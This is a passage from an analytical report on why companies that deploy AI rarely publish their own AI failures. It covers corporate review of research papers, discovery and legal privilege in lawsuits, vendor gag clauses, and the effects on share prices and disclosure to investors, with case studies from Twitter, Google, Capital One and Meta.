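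A delay of a few months harms a report on an AI failure more than it harms most medical research. The vendor may release another version of the model, and a reviewer can then reasonably ask whether the result still matters. The analyst may change jobs, and her successor may not want to spend weeks answering comments on someone else's work. Access to the data can also end. The pymetrics contract required the university to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement's end, which would make it difficult to answer a late request for a new analysis.

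A long chain of reviewers can stop many papers even if each reviewer is lenient. If six reviewers each approve 90% of papers and decide independently, only 53% of papers pass all six. This is only a rough guide, because real decisions are not independent. A lawyer's worries, for example, can make a manager more cautious.

### Twitter's image-cropping study

Twitter published one of the best-known accounts of a company's own AI failure. From 2018 it used an algorithm to choose which part of a photo to show in users' timelines. In 2020 users complained that the algorithm favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its tests so far had not shown racial or gender bias, but promised to test further and share what it found.

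The further tests did find bias. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (19 May 2021) describes joining pictures of two people at random and recording which one the algorithm chose. Without bias, each picture would have had a 50% chance. The results differed from this by 8% in favour of women over men, 4% in favour of white people over Black people, 7% in favour of white women over Black women, and 2% in favour of white men over Black men. Twitter also checked whether the algorithm focused on women's bodies and found no evidence that it did. About three images in 100 were cropped around something other than the head, such as the number on a sports jersey.

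By the time Twitter published *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), along with its code, it had already begun to show standard photos in full on its phone apps. The paper thanks ten people for reviewing it, including Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director on the company's AI ethics team. This is unusually open about who reviewed a paper, though it doesn't show what the reviewers changed. By August, outside researchers had found that the cropping algorithm also tended to ignore people with white or grey hair, headscarves or wheelchairs (Collier, 2021, *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*).

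Publication was easier for this company than it would be for most deployers because users had already exposed the problem, the company had promised to report back, and it could remove the feature with little loss. A hospital that finds an unknown fault in a model it depends on has none of these advantages.

Syme, in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*, summarises a Wired report based on interviews with six former employees. Twitter's ethics team hurried out several papers before Elon Musk took over in October 2022 because its members expected him to cut the team. Three weeks before the takeover, they posted a study of bias in content moderation on an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. About a week after the takeover, Twitter fired all but one of them, and the last left later in November. Gizmodo (2022) found posts about the layoffs from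 around half a dozen members. An employee's freedom to publish may therefore depend on particular managers and end when those managers leave.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

The most detailed account of reviewers changing papers is Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which drew on internal messages and interviews with researchers. Google, a large developer, already checked papers for trade secrets. In 2020 it added a rule that researchers should consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, self-driving vehicles and insurance.

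Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide real challenges. The researchers removed all references to Google products. Their draft had warned of "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results", but the published paper stated that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. According to a source, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in another paper after reviewers asked them to.

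A third paper showed that AI models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers. The review led them to cut a discussion of how such copying might break copyright or European privacy law, but Google published the technical finding.

That December, the researcher Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. She says Google fired her for questioning an order not to publish it, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" process. Jeff Dean, a senior executive, objected that the paper dwelt on harms without discussing work to reduce them, and said Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.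 The three known interventions are few compared with 200 papers, but they include only those that employees revealed to reporters.

Later reports suggest that Google's review became stricter and more commercial. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times investigation based on seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, the company's frontier lab. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the investigation as saying that the lab introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab held back work showing that Google's models performed worse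 than others, which protecting Google's image would explain, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which it would not.

### What review protects, and how often it blocks

Some review is useful. Without it, a hospital could publish details that identify a patient, and a paper on extracting private data from a model could help attackers do the same. Review can also catch mistakes. Twitter's first tests missed a bias that its later ones found, and an equally weak test could also have found a bias that did not exist. If a hospital published a false report of a failure, other hospitals might switch off a model that works.

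The objection to this kind of review is that the reviewers work for the company that bad news would hurt, and are likely to examine bad news harder than good. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts had reduced hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on interventions that failed, though the company has presumably tried some. Readers who see only the successes will overestimate how well such measures work. The pymetrics contract suggests a compromise in which reviewers have a deadline and may remove confidential details but not conclusions.

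Nobody appears to have surveyed employees of companies that deploy AI about how often review delays or blocks their work. The nearest comparison is *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal and colleagues, 1997), which surveyed more than 2,000 scientists at leading US research universities. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included patent applications, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of undesired results. Scientists with industry research ties were more likely to report delays. The survey shows that long delays were common in a field with commercial interests. Its 20% figure can't be used as an estimate for AI deployers, because professors choose what to publish far more freely than a bank's data scientists do, and some of the delays had nothing to do with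 a company.

Companies keep their reviews confidential, so outsiders have to infer most of the effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements, and argue that companies have probably suppressed much more research than has leaked. That is plausible, but leaks come disproportionately from employees who are angry about a decision, so they can't show how often review goes wrong. Published papers have the opposite bias because they passed review. Counting publications doesn't solve the problem either. The AI Disclosures Project, for example, could not distinguish safety papers that reviewers had stopped from papers that nobody had written. A company could provide better evidence, without revealing what any paper contained, by publishing how many papers it reviewed, how long each review took and how many papers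 their authors withdrew.

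## Lawsuits, legal privilege and vendor contracts

In a US lawsuit, the opposing side can usually obtain a company's internal documents about findings it chose not to publish, so lawyers worry about what employees write down as well as what the company releases. Even a company that doesn't fear lawsuits may have signed a contract that forbids it to publish.

### How a memo becomes evidence

Suppose an analyst at a US retailer checks a sample of chatbot conversations about refunds and tells her manager in a memo that the chatbot gives wrong advice in 3% of them. The chatbot handles 20,000 refund conversations a month, so about 600 customers get wrong advice each month. The retailer leaves the chatbot running until the vendor's next release, and six months later a group of customers sues.

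The customers' lawyers get the memo through **discovery**, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents. They might ask for everything the retailer has on the chatbot's accuracy, and the retailer would have to search its email, chat messages and shared folders. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and if it destroys electronic ones to deprive its opponent of them, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company. The rule against hearsay won't keep the memo out of the trial, because it doesn't apply when a plaintiff uses an employee's statement about her own work against her employer.

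Discovery does not by itself make a document public. Judges often order both sides to keep sensitive material confidential, and outsiders may see the document only if a lawyer files it publicly or shows it at trial.

Many US courts decide whether a company took the reasonable care that negligence law requires by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If 3% of chats contain a wrong answer and each wrong answer costs a customer $30 on average, the expected loss is $0.90 per chat, or $18,000 a month across 20,000 chats. The retailer fails the test if it could have prevented the errors for $5,000 a month. Plaintiffs can take P, the number that outsiders find hardest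 to estimate, from the memo. US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in ordinary negligence claims, so these customers would more likely sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, or under consumer-protection law.

The customers might also argue that the retailer failed to warn them. The date of the memo matters most for this claim because it proves when the retailer knew. From that day, the retailer could have added a line telling customers to check the written refund policy.

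Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, usually require proof of a worse state of mind. California, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety. A 3% error rate wouldn't prove such disregard, but a manager's reply saying "leave it, refunds are down" might.

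The memo could also help the retailer. If the manager had corrected the chatbot within a week, it would be good evidence that the company checks its systems and acts on what it finds.

### The risk of not testing, and later repairs

Failing to check for errors would not have protected the retailer, because negligence also covers what a company should have known. Moffatt won without any internal memo. The retailer's chat logs would still exist, and an expert for the customers could check 1,000 conversations and estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. The analyst's memo saves the plaintiffs that expense and shows when the company knew. Ignorance is a better defence against punitive damages, which depend on state of mind, but a jury may take a deliberate refusal to look as a sign of disregard.

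Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence removes one reason to leave a known fault alone. A plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If a retailer corrects its chatbot in June, a customer the chatbot misled in May can't argue that the correction proves the old version was faulty. The customer could still use the correction for another purpose, such as showing that a better version was feasible, if the retailer denies that it was. The rule doesn't help the retailer against a customer misled in July, because the correction came before the loss.

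Many courts apply Rule 407 to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it. The retailer can therefore fix its chatbot with little risk that the fix will be used against it in court, but a written explanation of why the chatbot failed, which is what other companies would learn most from, can still be used as evidence.

### The Capital One report

Companies try to protect such explanations with **legal privilege**, which lets them withhold certain communications from an opponent in a lawsuit. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including communications with experts the lawyer needs in order to advise. A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so if the analyst had written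 her memo to the retailer's lawyers for legal advice, the customers might never see the memo but could still get the chat logs.

Most of the evidence on how companies use these rules comes from cyberattacks. In July 2019 the US bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent the law firm a report that set out a timeline, analysed which controls had failed and recommended repairs. The law firm then shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

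Capital One's customers sued and demanded Mandiant's report on the data breach. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over on 26 May 2020, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). The bank had first retained Mandiant in 2015, partly so that it could respond quickly to an incident. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020) reports that a district judge upheld the order on 25 June because Capital One had failed to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The earlier retainer, the number of people who received the report, and the bank's decision to pay Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses all counted against Capital One.

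Lawyers have turned rulings like this into a checklist. Debevoise, which had advised Capital One, tells companies in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) to have lawyers hire the investigators, pay them from the legal budget and keep repairs outside the scope of the investigators' work. Sharing the findings widely with business and technical teams weakens a claim of privilege. Companies can also run separate investigations for the lawyers and the engineers. A court accepted this approach from the retailer Target in 2015, but in 2021 another court rejected it in a different case because there was no evidence that the second investigator had done any work on the incident.

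### Reports that nobody writes

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how this advice affects investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer received written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% of the time after it. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

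When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually shape it. One lawyer told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". He also said he had asked investigators to leave their nine suggested repairs out of the report, because he feared that the client would carry out only three and then suffer another attack that one of the others would have stopped.

The people who have to fix the system may learn little. Most lawyers limited high-level discussions to a few decision-makers, and the engineers who knew the system best would often join a call, supply a fact and leave. Many lawyers thought it was enough to give security advice orally. Investigators disagreed, and complained that lawyers garbled technical advice when they passed it on. One investigator pointed out that he could not read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person listening might soon leave the company.

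Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the victim's security had been good. The reports that exist therefore make companies look more careful than they were, and the worst failures are the least likely to be explained in writing.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. They recruited many participants through law firms that insurers recommend, and did not interview companies' own general counsels. They did not measure whether companies that went without a report later suffered more attacks. But lawyers had little reason to invent a practice that made them look bad, and the investigators independently described the same practice.

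### Whether the same thing happens with AI

No comparable interview study of AI failures appears to exist. But the same privilege rules apply, and an investigation of a serious AI incident would serve both legal and technical purposes, much as Mandiant's did. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a customer's death, the company would probably call its lawyers early, and the lawyers would have the same reasons to avoid a written account.

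Engineers find most AI failures through routine monitoring, before anyone expects a lawsuit. In that respect, the failures resemble the weaknesses a company finds when it tests its own security. Courts rarely protect records of such tests from disclosure. Even so, Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that this stopped companies from testing, because the benefits of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. But some lawyers toned down alarming language or kept a bad assessment in draft.

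If AI follows the same pattern, companies will keep testing for ordinary errors but describe them cautiously, and they will keep the least detailed records of their most serious incidents. But companies may have less incentive to test their AI than their security. A bank loses money when hackers get in, but it may lose very little when its credit model wrongly rejects a borrower.

### McGregor's argument about liability

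Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, and hoped that companies would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames tort liability for their failure to do so. A plaintiff seeking damages in tort must establish a harm, and an incident record describes one. A company that keeps detailed, honest records of AI incidents is therefore creating material that plaintiffs may obtain in discovery, and this risk is greatest for the companies best able to explain AI failures.

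McGregor notes that instead of incident reports, many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which avoid the language of harm. This may reduce the risk that a jury sees a damaging phrase, but it offers little protection from discovery, since a court can order a company to hand over a bug report as easily as an incident report.

He proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into new engineering requirements, without adding to the company's liability. He was working with Arcadia Impact on how to do this. He advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing security flaws and companies are less likely to resist. Governments could add other harms later.

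The proposal for companies could make their products safer, but no one else would learn what had gone wrong. It also relies on lawyers to convey technical lessons, and investigators of cyberattacks said lawyers often did this badly. Some parts of the process would not be secret either. For example, an instruction to engineers to "link every refund answer to the written policy" looks like an ordinary business document, so a plaintiff could probably get it.

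McGregor's explanation fits how lawyers behave after cyberattacks, but he offers no data on companies' decisions about AI. Companies might share little even if nobody could sue them, because they would pay for reports that mainly benefit others. Comparing countries where plaintiffs have more or less access to company documents would help separate the two explanations. If liability is the main obstacle, companies should share more where plaintiffs have less access.

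### What internal research did in the social media trials

McGregor's main example is a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, and news reports support his account. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), a Los Angeles jury blamed Instagram and YouTube for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman who had used them compulsively as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Good Morning America reported that the jurors voted ten to two in her favor on every question about negligence and failure to warn. They also found malice, which allowed them to consider punitive damages (Fortune, 2026).

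The verdict is not final. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that in June the trial judge refused to overturn it or order a new trial, and that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that YouTube also challenged it.

The woman's lawyers showed jurors an internal memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. In his closing argument, her lawyer cited other internal documents to argue that senior people at both companies knew their products were harming children. In a separate trial that ended the day before, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in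 both trials, told Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, that Meta's internal findings seemed to contradict how it portrayed itself publicly.

Nobody can say how much the research influenced the jurors. In Los Angeles they also heard five weeks of testimony, including from therapists, engineers and the woman herself, and some of the most quotable documents were about business strategy. That case concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, so it is only indirect evidence about AI models that give wrong answers. But companies that deploy AI still have reason to pay attention. In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, Olson (2026) puts Meta's recent penalties at $42 billion and notes that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades.

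The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a concern that some companies may decide to do less of this research or restrict access to it. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta data analyst defended secrecy to a Tennessee jury, saying the public would misinterpret and misrepresent user research, as he believed had happened after a famous leak.

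The trials also give companies a reason to be candid, because internal findings are especially damaging when they contradict what the company has said publicly. If Meta had published its research and warned parents, plaintiffs would have had the evidence sooner but would have found it harder to argue that Meta misled anyone. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the best evidence on whether candour leads to more legal claims comes from hospitals.

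### New rules on evidence in Europe

European courts generally give plaintiffs much less access to an opponent's documents than US courts do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive narrows this gap for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were careful.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious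 malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules make it less useful for a company to avoid writing a report. One US lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that it was much easier to tell plaintiffs that no report existed than to fight over whether to hand one over. But under the directive's recitals, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant has to compile from the evidence it holds. A manufacturer with no test records may also find it hard to persuade a court that its model worked properly.

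In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm under strict liability gains nothing by hiding risks because it pays for all the harm anyway. In practice, claimants must prove a defect or rely on a presumption, so a manufacturer can benefit if claimants never learn what went wrong.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not financial loss or discrimination alone, so it would not help a customer who missed a refund or a borrower whom a biased model rejected. The usual defendants are manufacturers and importers. A hospital that buys a model is normally outside the directive's scope, but one that builds or substantially modifies a model may be covered. Evidence that a defendant discloses to a claimant need not become public.

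### What insurers do with the findings

Insurers pay for many of these lawsuits and could use the findings to judge which customers are risky and help prevent future losses. But Schwarcz and colleagues found that after cyberattacks, insurers virtually never received written material from the investigators, even though the insurers often paid for the investigation. Lawyers feared that sharing a report would forfeit its privilege, and some feared that the insurer would use it to refuse the claim or raise the premium. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photographs.

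Insurers mostly accepted this because they would also have to pay if plaintiffs obtained the report and won. Some worried about losing business if they asked for more, and others lacked the expertise to use a forensic report. Staff who set prices wanted the information more than staff who handled claims did.

AI insurance is at an earlier stage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that most of the risk from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, falls under existing policies that don't mention it or account for it in their premiums. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. The report, whose lead author works for an AI underwriting company, proposes that insurers build a shared incident database and encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

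If insurers paid claims only after receiving a report, companies would have a strong reason to write one. This could also revive the dispute over privilege, because a company facing a lawsuit would have to choose between protecting its defence and collecting its insurance. Waiting until the lawsuit ends would avoid much of this conflict. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safety practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. For AI, the disadvantage is the delay, because the model that caused a lawsuit may be out of use before the lawsuit ends.

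### Contracts that forbid publication

A contract can block publication even when nobody is likely to sue over the failure. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results (measurements of the product's performance) without the vendor's consent. Such a term is often called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin researcher whose database tests in the 1980s embarrassed Oracle. A retailer that signed one might be free to measure its chatbot's error rate but not to publish it beside a rival product's.

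These clauses are not always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a term that restricted benchmarks and reviews, partly because its wording suggested that the restriction came from the law rather than the company. But most customers will never test a clause in court, and a hospital manager who sees that a contract requires written consent for publication has an easy reason to drop the paper.

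Ordinary confidentiality terms can have the same effect, even if they don't mention tests. If a contract treats a product's performance as confidential information, it may cover the retailer's 3% figure, even though the retailer's own analyst produced it. Such contracts usually allow disclosure under a court order, so the customers who sue could see the figure, but other retailers using the same chatbot could not.

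Settlements can end a case before its evidence becomes public, and a defendant has the most reason to pay for that when its documents are most damaging. TikTok and Snap were also defendants in the Los Angeles case, but both settled for undisclosed sums before the trial began, so jurors never had to decide what either company knew. An injured person may reasonably prefer a certain payment to years of appeals, but documents under a court confidentiality order may then stay confidential.

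### Gag clauses in health-record software

A **gag clause** is a contract term that forbids a customer from publishing a product's faults or test results. US hospitals' contracts for health-record software used to contain many such clauses, which often covered screenshots. A screenshot can show some faults much more clearly than prose can, such as a prescribing screen that fills in the wrong dose by default or an alert that appears where nobody looks.

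Since 30 June 2020, the US regulation 45 CFR 170.403 has restricted these clauses for developers of federally certified health software. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, they may not restrict communication about the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data, users' experiences with it, how people have used it, or the developer's own practices in exchanging health data. Hazard reports to government agencies, accreditors and patient safety organisations have the strongest protection, and may include the developer's confidential information.

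Public statements have less protection. A developer may restrict information about parts of the software that users don't see, and may protect its intellectual property as long as it allows fair use. It can require people to share only as many screenshots as they need and not to alter them, except to resize them or add notes. It may also keep pre-release test results confidential, but can't use this to stop people from discussing the released product. Developers can't enforce old clauses that break the rule, but they don't have to remove them until they next renew or change the contract.

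The exception for hidden parts of the software could matter a great deal for AI. A nurse could publish a screenshot of a sepsis alert that came too late, but the vendor might stop the hospital from publishing the formula behind it. The rule doesn't cover companies that sell separate AI tools but no certified health software, or vendors that supply banks and retailers.

Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic health record “gag clauses” and the prevalence of screenshots*, checked whether researchers used their new freedom. They searched for US articles on the usability and safety of health-record software and counted those with a screenshot of a design or technical problem. They found 6 among 79 relevant articles (7.6%) from 2015 to 2019, and 3 among 40 (7.5%) from 2020 to April 2023. Two of the team also judged which of the other articles would have benefited from a screenshot, and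 found eight in each period, or 10% of all the earlier articles and 20% of all the later ones.

The result is less precise than the nearly identical percentages suggest. With so few articles, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way, so the true share could have doubled or fallen to almost nothing. The apparent rise in articles that needed a screenshot could also be due to chance.

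The timing makes an effect harder to detect. The later group includes articles from the first half of 2020, before the restriction began, and others that researchers may have written under the old rules. Bapna and colleagues add that some earlier authors may never have considered including a screenshot because of the legal risk. The study also counted only journal articles, so it would have missed any increase in the screenshots hospitals shared in training sessions, online posts or reports to safety organisations.

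The study provides reasonable evidence against a very large, rapid increase in published screenshots, but it can't show why there wasn't one. Bapna and colleagues suggest that authors and publishers may not have understood the rule, or that hospitals may have feared retaliation from vendors they rely on for repairs and upgrades. Interviews with authors who described a fault without showing it could help distinguish these explanations. If dependence on the vendor is the main obstacle, banning gag clauses in AI contracts would remove the legal threat, but hospitals would still have much the same reason to stay silent.

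## Reputation, share prices and filings to investors

Fear for its reputation gives a company a reason to hide an AI failure, but bad publicity may cost less than managers expect. Air Canada made headlines over a claim worth $650.88, and outsiders can't tell whether it sold fewer tickets as a result. Researchers rarely see a company's bookings or cancellations, so they mostly study its share price, which reflects what investors think the news will cost the company.

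### What happens to the share price

An **event study** compares a share's return around the day of some news with the return expected from the market's movement. If the market rises 1% and an airline's shares, which usually track it, fall 2%, the abnormal return is −3%. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over several days.

Song, Deng and Wang used this method on 120 failures of AI services and found larger losses for small firms and for failures of accuracy. The effect of size is unsurprising, because a single product makes up more of a small firm's business. Inaccuracy may alarm investors because it makes them doubt that the product works at all. But all 120 failures had become public, and journalists tend to cover the worst ones, so a retailer that publishes a modest error rate for its chatbot would probably see a milder reaction.

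Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* that five US financial companies lost an average of 21.04% after AI incidents, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one very large loss could account for most of the average. For example, the average would also be 21% if four companies lost 5% and the fifth lost 85%. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a typical bank would lose. Companies with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without them, but the incidents may not have caused these problems, since a struggling bank may take less care with its AI.

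Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how investors price the risk of AI failures in general. They argue that the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made investors think harder about AI's dangers as well as its benefits. They excluded technology firms so that their results would reflect the use of AI rather than its development. They sorted the other listed US companies by ESG rating, which scores how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after the release, the lowest-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9% and the highest-rated fifth about +1%. The ratings mattered more for companies with more exposure to AI, and the social part of the rating, particularly data privacy, explained most of the effect.

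Insurance against a crash in the low-rated companies' shares also became more expensive, while analysts' profit forecasts for high- and low-rated companies did not diverge. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding shares they now saw as riskier. An ESG rating is a crude measure of how carefully a company uses AI. Other news may also have moved prices in the same fortnight, though low-rated companies also did worse a year later, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. If the conclusion is right, investors have already marked down companies they expect to be careless, and a careful company could gain by publishing evidence that it is careful.

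Share prices don't reflect everything managers fear, because an executive can lose a job over a failure that investors consider unimportant. Many deployers, including nonprofit hospitals and private companies, have no traded shares, so event studies can't measure how publicity harms them.

### Whether a warning softens the fall

A company might limit the damage an AI failure does to its share price by warning investors of the risk in advance. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. This makes sense if investors had already lowered the price when they read the warning. But companies that issue warnings may differ in other ways. For example, they may be larger, so any one incident would matter less to them anyway.

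Other studies have mixed findings on how investors respond to the warnings themselves. Wang and Yen, in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, found that investors place a positive value on AI risks disclosed in annual reports, perhaps because they take the disclosures as a sign that the company understands the risks. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), companies that disclose more AI risks have more volatile shares. Both findings can be true, since a company with risky AI may still do better by showing that it knows the risks. All these studies concern warnings about what could go wrong, so they offer little guidance to a bank deciding whether to admit that its credit model has already failed.

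### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

The best evidence on concealment comes from cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Companies' share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed attack.

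Amir and colleagues argue that managers disclosed the mild attacks and withheld the severe ones, which would account for some of the 2.9% gap in company value. Some of the gap may also be a penalty for concealment. The comparison can't separate the effect of severity from that of concealment, so it doesn't show that disclosing an attack saves a company 2.9% of its value. The researchers also couldn't include attacks that nobody ever discovered, so the comparison leaves out cases where managers hid an attack successfully.

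Suppose a severe attack would cut a company's share price by 3% if the company disclosed it and by 3.6% if someone else did. A manager who cared only about the share price would hide the attack unless the chance of discovery was above 83%. Even a sizeable penalty for concealment may therefore fail to get companies to disclose attacks when discovery is unlikely.

Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose a cyberattack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. By then, suspicion has lowered the share price, so staying silent does less to protect it. This resembles economic models in which a firm stays silent only while outsiders can't tell that it has something to hide.

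The public is much more likely to suspect some AI failures than others. Customers can post screenshots of a chatbot's wrong answers, and the company then has little to lose by confirming the problem. Twitter published its study of image cropping after users had complained for months. A rejected borrower sees only the rejection, so the public may never suspect a bank whose credit model makes too many mistakes. If managers treat AI failures as they treated cyberattacks, they will mostly confirm failures that the public already suspects.

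Discretion over disclosure also gives insiders an opportunity to trade on what they know. In later work that they summarised for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same researchers found significant insider trading when companies withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it. No comparable law covers most AI failures, so managers have at least as much discretion over disclosing them.

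Surveys by security vendors offer weak evidence that organisations already commonly conceal AI breaches. HiddenLayer, for example, which sells protection for AI systems, has reported that many organisations keep AI security incidents quiet to protect their reputation. But the company profits from alarm about such breaches, nobody can check the anonymous answers, and respondents may disagree about what counts as an AI breach. A security breach is also different from a model giving wrong answers.

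### What US law makes companies tell investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States have less freedom to stay silent than other deployers, because they must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. US companies file an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly updates on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K when certain important events happen.

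What companies have to disclose to investors depends largely on **materiality**. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. For uncertain events, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect. Suppose a lender sees a one-in-ten chance that bias in its credit model will lead to a $200 million fine, an expected cost of $20 million. That would very likely matter to investors if the lender earns $100 million a year, and probably wouldn't if it earns $50 billion. The harm to rejected borrowers is the same in both cases, but it affects materiality only if it ends up costing the lender money.

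The annual report must include a section on **risk factors**, the most significant dangers to the business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that large companies recently devoted an average of 13 pages to risks, and that false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC action, private lawsuits or criminal charges. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Among the 100 largest US companies, the figure was 85%, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026).

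Companies face less legal risk for staying silent than for telling a **half-truth**, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the company to disclose the fact, though the SEC can still act. But a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened, for example if a bank writes that its credit model "could" treat some groups unfairly after its own analysts have found that it does.

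The SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook, the education company Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo. All three cases concerned breaches or misuse of data. Facebook paid $100 million to settle. A federal appeals court later let investors pursue a similar claim against Facebook, though other appeals courts apply the principle more narrowly. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without settling the question.

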